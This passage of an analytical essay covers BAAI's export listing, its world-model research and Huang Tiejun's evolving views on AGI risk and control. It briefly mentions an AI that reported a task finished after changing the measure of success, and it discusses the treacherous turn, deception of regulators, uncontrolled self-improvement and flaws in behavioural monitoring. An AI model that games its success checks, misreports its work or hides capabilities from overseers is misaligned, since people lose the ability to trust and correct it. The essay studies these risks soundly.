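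The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives joint grounds for listing BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company whose stated address is on the same floor of the same building as one of BAAI's. According to the rule, the two had acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization", and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The rule doesn't specify which of the two did what, or name any model, purchase or military customer. BAAI develops large models, but the chips may well be the company's.

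BAAI now needs a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and officials will refuse applications by default. The requirement also applies to some goods made outside the United States with American technology, which matters a great deal for advanced chips. A committee of several government departments can add a name to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

BAAI said in a statement that it was "shocked" that the US had added "a private non-profit scientific research institution" to its Entity List, and called the decision wrong and without any factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI also said its research is open to the public and that it takes part in international talks on AI safety.

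These are not strong rebuttals. "Private" may accurately describe BAAI's legal form, but the city set up the institute and supports it. Openness doesn't answer the charge either, because an army can download an open model, and an institute that publishes most of its work could still do some for the military. But the accuser normally has to show evidence, and the Commerce Department published none, so an outsider can't tell whether the charge is true.

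### The turn to world models

By 2026 BAAI had shifted its main focus away from language. Wang told Luo that BAAI had begun working on world models in 2023 and expected them to be the main area of competition over the next decade.

A language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Wang defines a world model as one that predicts the next physical state. In symbols, if *s* is the state of a scene and *a* is an action, the model has to learn a function *f* such that

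*s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

His example is a table with a cup of coffee and a capped bottle of water on it. Knocking over the coffee ruins the carpet, while knocking over the bottle probably does little harm. People know this and carry the coffee more carefully. A robot would have to predict both outcomes before it moved its arm.

Wang doesn't count video generators as world models, because a video can look convincing and still get the physics wrong. He admits the field hasn't settled on a method. Some groups build on pixels, others on three-dimensional structure or more abstract visual representations. BAAI is closest to a fourth group, which starts from language, though BAAI combines language with vision. Emu3.5, which it released in October 2025, learns text, images and video together by predicting the next token, as a language model does. In June 2026 its more ambitious model, Physis v0.1,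 was still in training, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). BAAI had also released RoboBrain Orca, a model for controlling robots, and was working on it with more than 50 companies.

In his June interview with 智东西, Huang argued for world models mainly on the grounds of generality. Many robot companies use vision-language-action models, which he described as three models joined together. He thinks these work well for a defined job such as moving boxes, and he doesn't blame companies for using them. But BAAI wants a robot that can cope with any situation, which he believes requires one model that learns to see, hear and act together. He also said that companies care about results, while a research institute looks for original methods, which may not improve performance straight away.

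The main obstacle to world models is a lack of data. Wang compared world models in 2026 to language models in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, though he thought three to five years might now be enough to gather the data. Text was already available on the internet, but nobody has a comparable record of what happens when people push, drop and carry things. Huang considers it too expensive to pay people to steer robots by remote control. He would rather collect data from people wearing smart glasses as they go about their day, or from robots that cover their own costs. He gave the example of table tennis robots, which could first play each other for the price of the electricity and, once they were good enough, train human players, who might pay to play.

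Huang expects robots to match people at everyday physical work in two or three years. Wang is more cautious and said wide deployment of BAAI's own models could take three years or longer. The forecasts are compatible, because a robot can work in a laboratory long before factory operators trust it. But Huang's forecast leaves little time to solve the data problem.

BAAI may also have less time than it thought. By November 2026 some people in the industry believed that general models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could replace specialised robot models. Wang replied that a model running in the cloud was a poor foundation for a factory, where one network fault could stop the production line, and that a robot handing an old person a cup of water must not spill it or serve it scalding. These are good objections to using today's general models to control robots, but a weaker defence of BAAI's approach,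 because OpenAI or anyone else could shrink a general model, run it on the robot and test it for safety.

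## Public positions on artificial general intelligence and its risks

Huang has written about artificial general intelligence (AGI) since at least 2015. Throughout that time, he has expected machines to overtake people and has wanted to build them anyway. His view of what people can do about the dangers has changed, and some of his recent remarks are hard to reconcile.

### The "superbrain" article

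In January 2015 the weekly newspaper 中华读书报 published Huang's article *人类能制造出“超级大脑”吗?* ("Can humans build a 'superbrain'?"). Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay from 2026, summarises it. Huang saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matches the human brain, since engineers could build a physical approximation of one or simulate it. He argued that such a machine would have advantages over the brain, because electronic parts can be faster and smaller than neurons, and many sensors are already more precise than human sense organs. Machines can also run without rest, work together in any number and improve their own design, and each improved version can do the same.

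The second half of this argument has aged better than the first, since large models reached their present level without copying a brain.

Huang thought a superbrain might be less narrow-minded than people, and that humanity could escape its physical limits by merging into the machine's "even more magnificent" evolution. He admitted he might be too optimistic and that nobody knew whether people would meet angels or devils.

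Huang expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass the brain. That looks like a good forecast, though it was hard to get wrong because it didn't predict the answer. AI now outperforms most experts at much of mathematics and programming, and serious debate is mostly about how soon it will do so at everything else.

Huang has continued to predict that AGI will arrive in about 2045. In 2015 he expected it to run on analogue hardware. In 2024 he said that in 20 years AI would perceive the world as people do and do anything they can, orders of magnitude faster, and asked, "What will be left for us to do?"

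In late 2026 that date looks late. It also seems hard to reconcile with his own forecast that robots will match people at everyday physical work within two or three years, which would leave little to achieve in the other 16 years. Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of modern cryptography, made a similar prediction at BAAI's 2026 conference, saying that machine intelligence would surpass humans and run the world by 2050, 智东西 reported.

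### The 2021 paper

In 2018 Chinese researchers were still arguing about whether anyone should work on AGI. Zhou Zhihua, a machine learning researcher at Nanjing University, advised against it in the China Computer Federation's magazine. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not settle for narrow AI and that nothing could stop the evolution of intelligence.

*针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (刘, 张 and colleagues, 2021) cites both articles and then discusses how to make AGI safe. Huang is sixth of the seven authors and Gao Wen is last, so it would be wrong to attribute every sentence to Huang, but the paper draws on four of his earlier articles. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work as part of a project on AI safety strategy.

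The authors define AGI as one system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a new system for each. They see three sources of risk:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** If a machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can check how often it is right overall. They can't fully trust any single diagnosis unless they know which facts about the patient it used.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket once failed because a number was too long for its hardware to store. AGI will have faults of this kind too, and hackers will attack it.
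- **Uncontrollable autonomous consciousness.** An AGI could write its own rules for improving itself. Each version would then improve faster than the last, until people no longer understood it.

The third is the most serious, but "consciousness" is a poor name for it, because a program that isn't conscious could still redesign itself.

Liu and colleagues would assess an AGI by its ability, motivation and behaviour. For ability, they use the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human skills as a landscape and computers' abilities as a rising sea. The critical moment comes when computers can design AI. On motivation, they worry that an AI that obeys while it is weak may stop obeying once it is stronger than people, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". On behaviour, they compare people and AGI to an employer and an agent, but warn that an AGI can devise its own strategies,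 so good conduct in early tests would be little evidence of good conduct later.

This last point is the best in the paper, and it weakens much of the advice that follows. For the research stage, the paper recommends making models interpretable, standardising how developers design, train and test them, and adding explicit rules that block forbidden actions one at a time. But such rules could miss a fraud in which every step is an ordinary bank transfer. The paper partly addresses this with software that monitors the whole sequence of actions and interrupts it if necessary. That software still has to judge the AGI by its behaviour, which the paper has just argued may not work.

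Once AGI is in use, they want protection against deepfakes, design errors and malicious third-party components. They also want developers to choose an AI's motives before it becomes more capable than they are, and to give it human values.

One of the paper's suggestions for instilling values is an evolutionary algorithm. The computer generates rules at random, an evaluation function scores them, and the program keeps the high scorers. Logogram objects that it isn't clear where the feedback would come from. This objection is fatal to the proposal as it stands, because whoever writes the evaluation function must already have put human values into it. The paper gives the example of an AI told to make people smile, which could make them happy or stimulate their facial muscles. Without those values, a function that scores smiles would favor the rule about muscles.

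Developers now often get such scores from human ratings, which supplies the missing part but rewards whatever the raters like. Liu and colleagues don't take up that option. They say that human values took so long to evolve that copying the process would be very difficult, and that it would suit only a simulation of a whole brain, citing Huang's 2015 article. The proposal for making AGI safe therefore depends on whole-brain simulation, which does not yet exist.

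Logogram finds the paper meandering and in places confused, and the Chinese text supports this. The authors list autonomous consciousness (自主意识) as a source of danger, but later use the same term when they recommend exploring how AGI might develop it as people do. Logogram suggests that the second passage may really be about learning efficiently from few examples, but a paper on risk still shouldn't use the same term for a danger and a goal.

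Still, the paper concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself uncontrollably, would by default lead to certain catastrophe, and that people must design a controlled explosion instead. This view is much darker than the one in Huang's 2015 article. Some of the difference may come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which the paper draws on heavily.

### The pause letter and the red lines

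Huang signed a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories carried on, but in mid-2025 Huang claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram rightly calls this implausible, since OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including o1, its first reasoning model.

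In these years Huang also distinguished dangers that arrive suddenly and frighten everyone at once, like the first atomic bomb, from those that build up slowly and are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. He put the flood of poor machine-written text in the second group. The pause letter was a response to sudden dangers, and a six-month pause does little about slow ones.

In March 2024 BAAI co-hosted a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. Huang, by then BAAI's chairman, was among those who signed its statement. It set out five red lines for AI systems:

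- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm.
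- **Deception.** No system should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The other lines depend on the one against deception, since a regulator can't enforce a limit if a system can hide having crossed it. The line on self-improvement is less strict than it first appears, because it allows AI to help design its successors as long as people approve and take part, and it doesn't specify how much they must understand of what they approve.

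### Stronger shields

In the same 2025 interview in which he credited the pause letter with delaying GPT-5, Huang argued for speeding up defences instead of slowing AI down. Asked whether pushing both capabilities and safety was a contradiction, he drew on the Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, which combines "spear" and "shield". He said the right response to a spear that is too sharp is to build a stronger shield, not to blunt the spear.

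Huang did not withdraw his support for the pause. Logogram notes that a six-month pause may not reduce AI's dangerous capabilities but certainly interrupts their development. One could hold both positions, since a pause gives people developing safeguards time to catch up, but Huang didn't make that argument.

The comparison works well for misuse. If criminals use AI to find flaws in software, defenders can use it to find and fix the same flaws first. It works badly for an AI that its own developers can't control, because the shield would probably be another AI that they can't control. Elsewhere Huang has called for people to match their enthusiasm for developing AI with effort to handle its risks, but has doubted that they will.

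### Control, consciousness and coexistence

At BAAI's conference on 12 June 2026, Huang answered a question about how to keep AI agents under control and ensure that they benefit humanity. He said that "control" and "ensure" were probably both unrealistic words, according to Sina Finance's *北大教授黄铁军* (2026), which is based on a transcript that he had not reviewed. He expects people and many kinds of agent to live together in what he called a "rational world", where they explain their reasons to each other.

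Huang responded to complaints that AI is a black box by saying that every human brain is one too. He said people will come to ask agents what their advice is based on, as patients ask doctors. He made a partial exception for medicine, harmful proteins and other safety-critical areas, where he said discussion can be completely open but must reach a definite conclusion before anyone acts on it.

The comparison with a doctor is incomplete because a patient can also rely on the doctor's licence, the courts and long experience of how people lie. An AI's explanation of its answer may have little to do with how the AI reached that answer. The 2021 paper was more careful here because it treated the relationship between people and AGI as different in kind from any between people.

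Huang also compared humans and AI to parents and children, who quarrel but can't be separated. 任 reports that Wang Jian of Alibaba Cloud only partly agreed. Wang warned against human arrogance and said that people fear every new technology at first, and that fire was at least as important and frightening to its first users as AI is to people now. Fire has no aims, so people need only learn to handle it, whereas children have aims of their own and parents do lose control of them, usually without disaster. But children grow up with abilities much like their parents', while Huang expects AI to be orders of magnitude faster than people.

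The next day he told 智东西 and other media that consciousness in the narrow human sense had not appeared in AI, but that AI already behaved in some ways as if it were conscious. This is a fair description of behaviour but weak evidence of experience, because a model trained on human writing would probably behave this way whether or not it was conscious. Huang also said that no research is entirely AI's own work until AI becomes self-aware, because a person still has to decide which problem to solve.

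Huang said that AI that evolves by itself was "feasible but not controllable", though he didn't want people to exaggerate the danger. He added that AI and humans may be able to coexist rationally because AI needs electricity and humans need food. This argument is weak because power stations and farms both need land and water.

He was much firmer about robots, saying that developers would never let them act freely and that their behaviour had to stay within rules. He said people could monitor everything a robot perceived and did, and correct it at any step, even before it moved.

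### Whether these positions fit together

Most of Huang's statements about controlling AI can be reconciled. In his fuller wording, people can't *completely* ensure control of AI, which leaves room for partial control. Similarly, cities set speed limits even though they can't guarantee that drivers will obey them. Rules for robots in 2026 are also compatible with doubts about controlling far more capable systems later.

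Huang's prediction, "feasible but not controllable," is also consistent with the 2024 red line against building self-improving AI, since the best reason to forbid such AI would be that it can't be controlled.

But he didn't go on to say so. Discussing self-evolution in 2026, he warned against exaggeration and talked about coexistence. In 2018 he had written that nothing could stop the evolution of intelligence, and if he still thinks so, he can only hope that the red line will hold. The kindest reading is that he supports the ban but doubts it will hold, and is thinking about what comes afterwards. That would be a reasonable position, but he should state it openly, because people who expect a ban to fail tend to put less effort into enforcing it.

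His remarks on robots are harder to defend. He described a robot's perceptions and intentions as completely transparent, one day after comparing agents to black boxes. Engineers can record a robot's camera images and the movements it selects, and they can stop the arm, but its intentions are hard to inspect because they lie inside a neural network. Huang's preference for a single model that handles vision, hearing and action may make this worse, since engineers could at least inspect what passes between three separate models. He was probably thinking of today's robots, which can be switched off and do little planning, but "black box" better describes the general-purpose robots he expects within three years.

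Self-improvement has become a more pressing question because of events since June. OpenAI warned on 22 September that self-improving AI could cause people to lose practical control over AI's development, according to 张 (2026), in *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* The company said that nobody had yet achieved fully autonomous self-improvement and that nobody should pursue it unless it could be done safely. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, described a smaller problem from his own experiments, in which an AI would report that it had finished a task when it had instead changed the measure of success. The kind of monitoring Huang has in mind would catch this only if somebody checked the measure as well as the report.

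### Private belief and BAAI's safety work

A senior scientist at a state-backed institute in China can't say whatever he likes. Logogram notes that prominent people there generally avoid contradicting Communist Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote. But they have considerable freedom on questions where the leadership has not settled on a view. Some may also talk about AI safety mainly to look farsighted.

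Huang is probably sincere on the main points. He was writing about superhuman machines in 2015, long before the subject could do much for his reputation. Logogram's sources are mostly in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, so such statements are unlikely to be a show for foreigners. He also told an audience at his own institute's conference that nobody can ensure control of AI, which would be an odd way to seek publicity. His silences are harder to interpret. He may have said little about enforcing the red lines because he has no answer, or because enforcement is the government's business.

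According to a Logogram essay, BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research, and Huang's call for stronger defences doesn't seem to match how the institute spends its resources. The essay contrasts BAAI with Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institute, which has one of the largest and best groups of safety researchers in China. Huang shares responsibility for BAAI's record with his successor, since he ran the institute for its first five years.

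BAAI has done more to bring people together. It led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 and co-hosted the 2024 meeting. At the opening of its 2026 conference, Diffie argued that developers should prove mathematically that programs meet their specifications. This work has some value because Chinese and Western scientists have few places to reach agreement, but it produces no methods for controlling AI.

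The best counterexample is from June 2026, when BAAI presented an agent for identifying harmful proteins, one of four agents it released that day. BAAI researchers had run a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, and found that AI agents could help someone screen for, obtain and synthesise harmful proteins. 智东西 reported that BAAI would soon publish the test results.

This is useful work on a serious danger, and it falls under the weapons red line. It is also the first half of the kind of shield Huang asked for in 2025, since it finds a route to a dangerous protein but doesn't close it. But it deals with people misusing AI, while BAAI has shown much less on AI that improves itself, the danger Huang calls uncontrollable, and AREX, another agent BAAI released that day, plans research, runs experiments and writes up the results on its own.
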